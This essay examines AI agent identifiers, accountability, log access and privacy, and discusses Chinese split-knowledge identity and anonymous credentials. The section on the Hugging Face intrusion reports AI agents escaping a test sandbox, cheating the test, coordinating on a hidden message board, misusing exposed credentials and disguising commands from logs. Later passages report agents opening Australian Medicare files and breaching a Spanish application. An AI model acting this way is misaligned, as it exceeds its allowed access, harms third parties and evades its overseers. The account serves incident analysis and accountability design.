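The scam-call scenario in the paper on IDs illustrates most of these steps. The victims notice the harm, police use the IDs to trace the first agent and its user through the deployers, and the deployers' logs should show what that user asked for.

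Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time here, since police could trace the calls' network addresses instead. Tracing them works only if the telephone company recorded the addresses, and it may require another warrant.

Saving time can matter a good deal. If, for illustration, the subagents make 5,000 calls a day and one in a thousand succeeds, each week saved spares 35 people. Identifiers may also do more than save time. A subagent on a deployer's servers would normally call from the deployer's network address, which thousands of other agents may share. An internet provider could then identify the deployer but not the customer, and police would have to search the deployer's logs by the time of each call to find out who the customer was.

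However, an ID cannot make a deployer respond. Chan and colleagues list unresponsive deployers as a limitation of a related scenario, in which several services report the same malfunctioning agent.

### Watching an agent without finding a defendant

He and colleagues base a general argument on linking an agent to a legal person. Three of the four work for state bodies with a role in China's agent-identity system, which provides that link, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

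He et al. distinguish four ways to hold agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them lasting reputations, preventing harmful acts, and attributing acts to a legal person. The first three are useful, but none gives a harmed party a remedy. Someone could watch everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation warns future customers but doesn't compensate those already harmed, and prevention sometimes fails. He et al. define attribution as a reliable way to trace a harmful act to a specific legal person, available only under due process. It has two links, from the act to the agent and from the agent to the person, and a legal proceeding joins them.

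He and colleagues limit the claim to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, and within that limit it seems right. The claim works less well as a criticism of earlier proposals. They cite the 2024 visibility paper as an example of accountability through watching, but that paper's definition of visibility includes "by whom", and its more detailed identifier can name the user, so the two positions differ mostly in emphasis.

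The path may also lead to the wrong person. He et al. concede that a definite principal can be a straw principal, someone who lends his name to the party in charge. The Chinese system checks a person's identity once and lets that person link further agents without a new check, which they admit makes fronts easier to use. A fraudster could pay a student £100 to link an agent, and the defendant would then be a student with no money who knew nothing about the fraud. To find the fraudster, investigators would need other evidence, such as who gave the agent its instructions and where the proceeds went.

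Even when the principal is honest, the fault may lie with the company that built the agent. In the system He and colleagues describe, principals run agents on their own equipment, and an act can be traced to the principal but not to the software's developer or the model's provider. If the workshop's agent were linked this way, the forty orders would be traced to the workshop's owner, who did nothing except buy a faulty product. The supplier may be content to recover its costs from him. He then has to show that the agent proposed one order and the software sent forty, and he can only do that with a log. If the software firm runs the agent, the fullest log is held by the company he wants to sue.

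He and colleagues also write that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it. This is doubtful as a statement about liability. A fraudster who skips the registration is just as guilty as one who completes it, but harder to find.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. Agents found a way out and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, together with the shorter account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives these dates:

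| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to the test and decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected software offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
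| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It ran the model on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. By 16 July it could describe what the intruder had done and identify it as a swarm of AI agents,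 but it did not know which model powered them. It had reported the matter to law enforcement without naming a culprit.

This is the situation He and colleagues warn about, in which an act is well documented but has no defendant. OpenAI and Hugging Face resolved it by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the affair is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for a precaution that Hugging Face had already taken.

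Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's files showed agents collecting credentials, and Hugging Face's showed somebody using them. Reid and colleagues describe failures between organisations that no single organisation's controls can address, and a single organisation may also be unable to investigate them alone. The server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI's report does not specify when Hugging Face found it.

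With an ID on the agents' requests, Hugging Face could have had OpenAI's name by 13 July, a week earlier than it did. But the requests probably would not have carried one, because the agents left the test environment by a route that OpenAI had not foreseen and used credentials that other people had left exposed online. Of these, 14 gave access to Hugging Face users' accounts. Anyone who traced the account names would first have reached those users, who had at worst been careless.

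The longer delay occurred inside OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, on-call staff knew which test the suspicious activity came from and that the agents were using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff decided the test did not have to stop. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand what the message board meant, although another team at the company had seen one in May. OpenAI had records and had tied them to the right agents, but it had no rule that such a finding must reach someone with the authority and knowledge to halt the test.

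OpenAI's planned changes address this gap. Under them, staff should pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A new protocol will define which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who decides to stop a test. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

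Better identifiers would have helped most in stopping the agents. Many test runs shared one credential for the software store that the agents turned into a message board, so staff could not use it to tell which run had done what. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. With a complete register of running models, they would have found it at once. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt tests by type of agent, workload or task.

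#### What investigators could rebuild

Both companies' logs made a detailed reconstruction possible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of this came from logs that the agents had left in an outside computing environment, and Hugging Face compared those logs with its own. A more careful intruder might have deleted the logs left outside.

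Only OpenAI's records showed the agents' reasoning and cooperation. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

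To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The records still had flaws of the kinds that log designers worry about:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its computing environment had restarted.
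- In about 7% of transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. These were small experiments, and the investigators found no large-scale falsification.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- The agents had chosen their own names. The investigators at first took one of these for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

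An official instance identifier on each message would have removed the last problem and much of the work of matching messages to transcripts. There would still have been too much material for people to read. The investigators relied on AI agents to analyse it, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and expect that some of the agents' errors remain in the findings.

#### Who is responsible

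OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and named itself, so it was easy to trace the agents to a legal person once the companies had compared their information. Identifying OpenAI did not settle who was at fault for what. Users had exposed their credentials, and both Hugging Face's systems and the software store had unknown flaws. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards and let it continue after the June alert.

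A court or a regulator would probably care most about those last two decisions, and the outside review did not examine them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise.

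METR wants future investigators to have more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's conditions, which include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and spoke with nine researchers but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Activity records and identifiers do not give outsiders any of this access, so a company has to grant it or a law has to require it.

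### Two cases with shorter public records

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the access happened during testing, and a government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

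OpenAI was again both developer and operator, so it did not need an ID to find out whose agent it was. Before Australia learned of the access, someone at OpenAI had to notice what the agent had done, and then OpenAI had to tell the government. Closer attention to logs would shorten the first delay. Only a decision or a duty to notify can shorten the second, because by then the company knows enough to send a warning. The article does not date the access or OpenAI's discovery of it, so the length of each delay is unclear. If the agent's requests had carried an ID, officials might have found OpenAI themselves, provided that they were checking the portal's logs for unusual access.

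In such a case, the developer still largely decides what it owes the victim. OpenAI's new response protocol covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate". The company has also announced a framework for investigating and disclosing cases of its models misbehaving, and published six reports with it, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. That framework is OpenAI's own policy, and publishing a report is different from promptly telling the organisation whose files an agent has opened. Twenty-two leaders, including Albanese, signed a call on 21 September for governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the United States, where OpenAI is based, did not sign.

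A duty to report breaches can bring an incident to light without establishing who is responsible. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach "allegedly carried out by an artificial intelligence agent" that used a known language model. The agent had got into an application, where it could alter personal data and view invoices. Biometric Update writes that the agent went rogue, but the AEPD's quoted wording leaves open whether somebody had told it to break in. If somebody had, that person is the obvious defendant; otherwise attention shifts to the operator's precautions and perhaps to the model's developer.

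EU data protection law requires an organisation that holds personal data to report most breaches of that data to its regulator, within 72 hours of learning of them where feasible. This can alert the regulator quickly, but the organisation can report only what it knows, and the company whose agent caused the breach may not know that anything happened.

Knowing which model the agent used does not identify the person behind it either, since a popular model may have millions of users. If a model provider hosted the model, the agency or the police could ask that company to search its logs for requests that match the time and target of the breach. If the victim's records included an instance identifier, the company could simply look it up. Without one, the search requires the text of customers' requests, which the provider may have deleted by the time the victim discovers the breach, perhaps three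 months later. If the intruder ran a downloaded model on his own computer, no provider would have logs of the requests.

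## Who may see which information

When a model provider searches its logs for an intruder's requests, it also has to search the requests of customers who did nothing wrong. Records detailed enough for an investigation contain a great deal about people nobody is investigating, so someone has to decide who may read them and how much each reader may see.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 visibility paper describes access by granularity, which is how much detail the records contain, and quantity, which is how many records a party may open.

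| Scale | Level | Example with purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Aggregated | Agents placed 2,000 of last month's 10,000 varnish orders |
| Granularity | De-identified | Agent 5D1 ordered ten tins for £480 at 09:02 on 2 November |
| Granularity | Identifiable | The workshop's agent ordered ten tins for £480 at 09:02 on 2 November |
| Quantity | All records | The software firm's whole log |
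| Quantity | Approved queries | Every agent that sent one supplier more than 20 orders in an hour |
| Quantity | Single records on request | One agent's log for 2 November, after the requester has given a compelling reason |

Under Chan and colleagues' rule, each party should get the least detail and the fewest records it needs for a legitimate purpose. For example, a statistics office might receive every monthly total but no individual orders, and a police officer might see only one workshop's log, including the name.

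Sometimes the minimum information an overseer needs includes a name. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects the identities of traders who deal above a certain volume, so that it can add up their trading across accounts and brokers. Without names, one large trader using five brokers could look like five medium-sized traders. Similarly, a fraudster with a hundred purchasing agents stays hidden until someone can see that the agents share a user. A code that stays the same for each user would be enough to group the agents, but whoever assigns the codes has to know who the users are.

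Totals can also reveal a single business's figures. If the workshop is the only furniture maker in its town, the town's total for furniture makers is the workshop's own figure.

### Receiving an ID and obtaining it later

The paper on IDs distinguishes parties that receive an agent's ID by dealing with the agent from parties that get it some other way. The varnish supplier, the payment company and the workshop's owner get the ID during the transaction. An auditor or regulator gets it from one of them or from stored records.

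The software firm can leave a field out of the supplier's copy, but it cannot control what the supplier does with the rest. Chan and colleagues note that information can reach recipients the issuer never intended, such as the public after a data breach or a government during a legal investigation. The firm would be wise to send the supplier only information it could accept becoming public.

### What each party needs

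Shi and DiFranzo argue that one record rarely suits every reader, since a full record may expose private data and a summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, all linked to the same action identifier. The supplier's view of a disputed order could then be four lines long, and an investigator could still use the identifier to find the complete entry. Jenkins and colleagues suggest testing such a design by asking whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

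For the workshop's agent, the minimum might look like this:

| Party | Identifier and deployer's contact | Orders | Workshop's name | Instructions and approval limit | Stored web pages and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnish supplier | Yes | Its own | For delivery | No | No |
| Payment company | Yes | Amounts and payees | As account holder | No | No |
| Software firm | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | For staff who handle faults |
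| Model provider | Yes | In the model's text, briefly | Only if the text contains it | In the model's text, briefly | In the model's text, briefly |
| Regulator | On request | Totals; single orders on request | With outside approval | With outside approval | With outside approval |
| Court | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant |
| Independent researcher | A code instead | De-identified sample | No | Through approved queries | Through approved queries |
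| Workshop's owner | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The supplier needs the workshop's name only to deliver the varnish. A seller of downloadable design software could do without it, and some techniques hide a user's identity from businesses while keeping it recoverable.

The payment company has its own legal duties to authenticate customers and protect payment details, so it cannot work with a code. It also sees which suppliers the workshop pays, and the varnish supplier must not learn this.

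The software firm and the model provider process the agent's text, so nobody can withhold it from them. Useful rules for these companies limit which employees may read the text and how long the company keeps it. The model provider may also compete with the firms whose text it handles, which would give it a conflict of interest.

A regulator mostly needs totals to notice a problem and individual records to investigate it, and doesn't need people's names until a pattern appears. A researcher who suspects that agents favour certain suppliers never needs people's names, but does need to see rejected offers. Those offers contain prices, which are trade secrets even when they can't be used to identify anyone.

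The owner's claim to see everything his own agent did is the strongest in the table, but the log may contain other people's data, such as emails from the supplier's clerk. Some users are also fraudsters, so the firm has reason not to disclose the exact thresholds that trigger its fraud checks.

### Enforcing the limits

Selective disclosure lets the software firm show different parties different parts of one signed ID. The difficulty is that an ordinary signature covers the whole text, so deleting a line makes the check fail. A common solution uses hash codes, or fingerprints, as tamper-evident logs do:

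1. For each field, the firm adds a random string to the value and computes a fingerprint of the two together.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints.
3. It sends the supplier the signed list, plus the values and random strings of the fields that the supplier may see.
4. The supplier recomputes those fingerprints, finds them in the list and checks the signature.

The supplier now knows that the firm vouched for the deployer's name and the agent's permissions, but it sees only a meaningless code in place of the approval limit. Without the random strings, it could compute the fingerprints of £100, £200 and so on until one matched the code, and so learn that the limit is £500.

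Some fields contain both information a counterparty needs and information it should not see. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system prompt, the standing instructions to a model. It may contain private details about the user as well as a jailbreak, which is text that gets the model to ignore its safety rules. An auditor could usefully tell the counterparty whether the prompt contains a jailbreak without disclosing the prompt.

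Role-based access limits which records each person in an organisation can see. At the software firm, a support worker might see the status of each order, while an engineer could open the stored web pages only after entering the number of a reported fault. This stops casual browsing but protects less against the firm itself, because whoever administers the software can usually change the rule.

For published totals, Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose a regulator asks how many firms' purchasing agents placed a duplicate order last month, and the true answer is 412. Adding or removing the workshop changes the count by at most one. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss from the answer. With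 ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the published figure falls within 6 of 412 about 95% of the time. A competitor who thought there was a 50% chance that the workshop was counted could be at most 62% sure after reading the figure, even if he knew whether every other firm was counted.

However, the protection weakens with each answer. Ten such answers can add up to ε = 5, at which point a competitor's 50% guess could become 99% certainty, so whoever answers has to keep a running total and eventually refuse. The noise in each answer would also obscure a true count of three, and by design the answers tell a regulator nothing useful about which agent is faulty.

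Another problem is that the company holding the records may not want anyone to study them. In a data trust, users or representatives accountable to them decide who may use the data. An association of small manufacturers could appoint trustees for its members' purchasing logs, and the researcher looking for biased agents would apply to the trustees instead of the software firm. Someone would have to pay the trustees, and the firm would have to give up control of the logs, so this seems unlikely to happen without legal pressure.

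When an investigation concerns a particular user, Chan and colleagues would require a demonstrated compelling need, approval by a third-party adjudicator, or both before identifiable records are released. A warrant for a deployer's logs works this way. The delay is tolerable because the agent can be stopped before the user is identified.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

Courts can override all of these arrangements, and have done so in one copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the news organisations wanted ChatGPT's outputs in order to study how it drew on their content and how often it attributed false statements to them.

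OpenAI's policy was to erase a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. It also removed text sent through its API after 30 days. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve this material, and days later she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overrule her.

The order covered OpenAI's free and individual paid accounts, Team accounts, and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

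If the workshop's purchasing agent had run on the ordinary API that summer, its text would have been subject to the order. The software firm might have told the workshop in good faith that the model provider deleted everything after 30 days, and a lawsuit involving neither of them would have made that untrue. The Decoder reports that some companies saw the order as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI. OpenAI's policy has an exception for legal duties, which weakens the complaint, but customers probably did not expect it to apply to nearly everyone at once.

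OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it said it would still store a limited set of data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

### The order to hand over a sample

The plaintiffs also wanted to read logs. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search those 20 million logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In terms of Chan and colleagues' scales, this would have replaced full access to de-identified records with approved queries. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company also offered aggregated data on how people had used ChatGPT.

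Wang rejected the proposal in November, and Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. Conversations that contain no news article can still help show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, so the judges considered them relevant.

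Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the plaintiffs may do with the logs. OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and removed the identifying details itself. According to OpenAI, only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would get access.

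Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because the users had submitted their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning fits agents less well, because although the workshop's owner chose to send his instructions to a model provider, the supplier's clerk never chose to send the provider the emails that the agent reads.

OpenAI has since relied on the sample. In a brief of 23 October 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations. The court has not ruled on that figure. If the figure is right, almost all the users in the sample had nothing to do with verbatim copying, as OpenAI had protested. But the plaintiffs could hardly have checked such a low rate if OpenAI had given them only the conversations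 its own search picked out.

One disclosure also tends to lead to another. OpenAI says the Times' lawyers supported their request by citing another AI company's agreement to hand over 5 million chats in an unrelated case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. If these do not overlap with the earlier 20 million, the total is 108 million, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had negotiated down.

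The parties are still disputing what OpenAI kept. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In a 14 August filing, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. Both sides have also asked the judge to decide central issues without a trial, and they were waiting for a ruling as of 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

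### What access limits cannot prevent

A court can punish a consultant who leaks a conversation in violation of a protective order, but that doesn't undo the disclosure. The firm also can't undo the disclosure if a careless setting reveals the workshop's approval limit to a supplier. It can change the limit afterwards, but not the workshop's name or past orders, so the settings for those need to be right from the start.

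Removing names from chat logs gives users only limited protection. In *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order applied. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an opinion piece, calls both protections "nonsense" and argues that a little work can link much of almost any large anonymised dataset back to individuals. The piece is too dismissive of the protective order, which at least limits who can try to identify users. Its criticism of anonymisation is reasonable, especially for chat logs, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words, and a filter for names and passwords will miss most of those details.

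Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user, and this risk applies to purchasing records too. Suppose a researcher's de-identified sample leaks, and it shows a workshop's agent ordering ten tins of varnish forty times in an hour on 2 November. The varnish supplier would recognise the workshop from its own sales records, and could then see what the agent bought from rival suppliers and at what price. Rounding the timestamps to the nearest month would hide the workshop, but it would also hide that the agent was stuck in a loop, which may be what the researcher is studying.

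Access limits don't protect users after a breach. Even if no identifier contains a user's name, the deployer probably keeps a database that links each identifier to a customer account. Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could steal this database or a government could force the deployer to open it. A thief who has the database and one supplier's order records can link those orders to named customers.

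The remaining defence is to keep less data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticised OpenAI on this point, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data. Deleting stored web pages after a month, for instance, would limit a thief to the last month's pages, but investigators would lose the older ones too.

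## Binding an agent to a person without revealing the person

A software firm that deletes most of its data still needs the database that links agents' identifiers to customers, because without it nobody could find the customer after an agent caused harm. The firm could do without the database if each agent carried proof that a person was accountable for it, without letting any business work out who that person was.

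Anyone can write down a car's number plate, but only the licensing authority and those it tells can link it to a name. He et al. describe the same idea for agents as separating association, which ties an agent to a verified legal person, from disclosure, which tells a business who that person is. By their account, companies that sell identity software for agents, such as Okta and Ping Identity, tie every agent to a verified sponsor and show the operator everything, so their customers cannot get association without disclosure.

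Suppose the workshop's owner runs his purchasing agent on his own computer. It asks six varnish suppliers for quotes and reserves stock with the cheapest. The owner would rather the suppliers didn't know his workshop is running low, since they might raise the price. They don't need his name to give a quote, but they want someone to be accountable if the agent makes forty reservations and nobody pays for them.

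### Two agencies, half the answer each

China has built a national system meant to satisfy both sides. Outsiders cannot inspect it, and almost everything known about it comes from He and colleagues. The team includes three state employees and Yifan He, whose company, Red Date Technology, helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. They are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, though, and most of the criticisms below start from points they concede.

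For the workshop's owner, the system would work like this:

1. He opens an application run by the State Information Center (SIC), a public body under China's economic planning agency. The application sends him on to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks his identity and his face. He does this once, however many agents he runs.
2. The ministry tells SIC that he is a verified person and supplies a code, the pairwise reference. SIC gets the same code for him every time, while any other organisation would get a different one. SIC never receives his name.
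3. SIC issues him a pseudonymous identifier. He installs a connector program from SIC, and his agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one. SIC then issues a credential, a signed statement that ties the agent's key to his pseudonymous identifier. It contains neither his name nor the reference.
4. When the agent reserves varnish, the connector uses the credential to make a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind this agent. The supplier checks the proof and stores it.
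5. If the agent reserves forty batches and never pays, the supplier complains. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference for that agent, then orders the ministry to name the person to whom the reference belongs.

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's name and the reference | Any knowledge of his agents |
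| SIC | The reference, his pseudonymous identifier, the agent's public key and address | His name |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain | The agent's address, which looks like an email address, and its public key | Any link to a person |
| Varnish supplier | Proofs showing which agent called and when | His name, the reference and the pseudonymous identifier |
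| Legal authority, after two orders | The reference and his name | |

If the workshop were a registered company, the state's register of organisations would take the ministry's place. He and colleagues consider this case less sensitive because company registrations are mostly public.

The split protects the owner well against theft, because a thief would have to copy both SIC's database and the ministry's to connect his name to his agents. It protects him less well against SIC itself, which can group his agents into a profile because they all share one reference. A single order to the ministry would then reveal his name. Giving each agent a separate reference would prevent the grouping, but it would complicate tracing and make it harder to cut off all of one person's agents together.

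SIC can revoke everything under one reference, after which each agent's next proof fails. Its procedure is to do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks, but it is technically able to act alone. He and colleagues leave open which agencies may ask and how a blocked person could appeal. They also admit that people who fail the face check are shut out, and that face recognition fails some groups more often than others.

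### What suppliers lose, and what they can still work out

If a supplier bans the agent, the owner can link a new one in a few minutes. The supplier can warn other suppliers only about the agent's address, not about the owner. To sue, it must first persuade an authority to trace the owner, because the design gives it no other way to learn the name, and the police may not bother for a £300 loss. He and colleagues defend this as deliberate, since any tool that let a cheated supplier unmask a customer would also let a supplier do so just to find out who was buying. That seems right, but it leaves people with small losses worse off than they would be with an ordinary customer account.

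The owner is also less anonymous than the table suggests. The agent has the same address everywhere, so a timber merchant, a screw wholesaler and a varnish supplier could pool their records and find a furniture maker who buys every second Monday, which in a small town is enough to identify the owner. Once the agent orders a delivery, the supplier has the owner's name anyway. Flanagan worries that, for private individuals, the information services exchange in order to trust an agent may identify its user, even though identifying the software as an agent need not. He and colleagues accept that no identity system can hide someone whose purchases reveal who they are.

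### Whether it launched, and whether anyone has to use it

He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and promised to report afterwards how often authorities had traced someone. It is unclear whether the launch took place. Chinese institutions announced several identity services for agents in the second half of the year, and none of them is recognisably this one:

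- In July, organisers of a Beijing conference issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents alongside seven guiding national standards, according to Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection, issues digital IDs*.
- In September, a state telecoms research academy extended a trial of its own agent identity network from Beijing to Xiamen, as the local newspaper reported in 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
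- CNNIC, where one of He's co-authors works, has developed a service with Alibaba Cloud that relies on domain names, certificates and a tamper-evident public log. Alibaba Cloud's *What is ATS* describes it, and the description includes no split between two agencies.
- On 4 November, a forum in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering agents' identities and looking them up. It could be the addressing part of the system, but 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) does not name the operator.

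Use was voluntary in July, when no law required anyone to link an agent to a person, and apparently still is. In late November, China's internet regulator and ten other bodies issued rules, effective 1 March 2027, on digital identities that people hold themselves. Registration is voluntary, the police verify individuals through the same national service, and the regulators encourage the use of these identities for agents, according to IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026). The rules also forbid services from using records of identity checks for profiling or marketing across contexts. That might restrain suppliers who want to pool their proofs, though the restraint would come from the law and not from the system's design.

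The choice of whether to link an agent to its owner may not last. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers and specific rules on agents, but does not yet settle how anyone will authenticate them. Owners may lose the choice even without a law. He and colleagues observe that the pressure to link an agent grows as more services demand proof. If all six varnish suppliers demand it, an owner who refuses cannot buy varnish.

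### Credentials the user controls

With the European Union's digital identity wallet, a government or other issuer signs statements about a person, who keeps them on a phone and chooses which to show. This is called selective disclosure. The person's agent might show a supplier only that its user is an adult who lives in Spain.

He and colleagues see three problems with wallets for agents. The user can decline to disclose anything, nobody can sensibly approve disclosures for an agent that makes thousands of decisions, and a court has no built-in way to learn the user's name. The first problem also applies to their own Chinese system, where linking an agent is optional, and the user could deal with the second by setting a standing rule. The main difference is the third. After forty abandoned reservations, a supplier that accepted proof that the user is an adult living in Spain may have nothing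 to trace, whereas a proof accepted in the Chinese system leads to a person, though that person may be a front.

Users of the wallet have to trust the issuer. EU law prohibits issuers from obtaining data that would let them track what people do with their credentials, unless the user authorises it. But the credential formats now planned repeat the same issuer signature each time, according to He and colleagues. An issuer that got hold of a supplier's records could recognise its own signature and work out whose credential it was. A wallet could hold a stack of credentials and use each one once. Suppliers could then no longer match signatures with one another, though an issuer with a list of what it had signed still could. (The same list would give a court its missing route to the owner, which is an awkward thing to find in a design that is supposed not to have one.)

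### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials close that leak by having the user's software send the supplier a zero-knowledge proof in place of the issuer's signature. The proof shows that a valid signature exists and reveals nothing else about it. Each proof looks new, so neither the issuer nor two suppliers sharing their records can tell that two proofs came from the same person. The user has to trust the issuer to check identities properly, but doesn't have to trust it not to spy.

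The disadvantages fall on everyone else. In the pure form, nobody can trace anything, and forty reservations by one agent look like single reservations by forty strangers. He and colleagues say that such a system provides immunity, not accountability, which is hard to dispute when a supplier is left with forty unpaid reservations. A well-known 2001 design by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya includes an optional manager who can recover a user's identity. Users then have to trust the manager to do so only when required, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggested dividing the role among several parties to reduce the trust needed.

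### Thresholds

Threshold cryptography can divide the power to reveal a user's name among several parties. The user's software encrypts the name and attaches the result to each proof. Only one key can decrypt it, and *n* parties hold shares of that key. Any *k* of them can together decrypt the name, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

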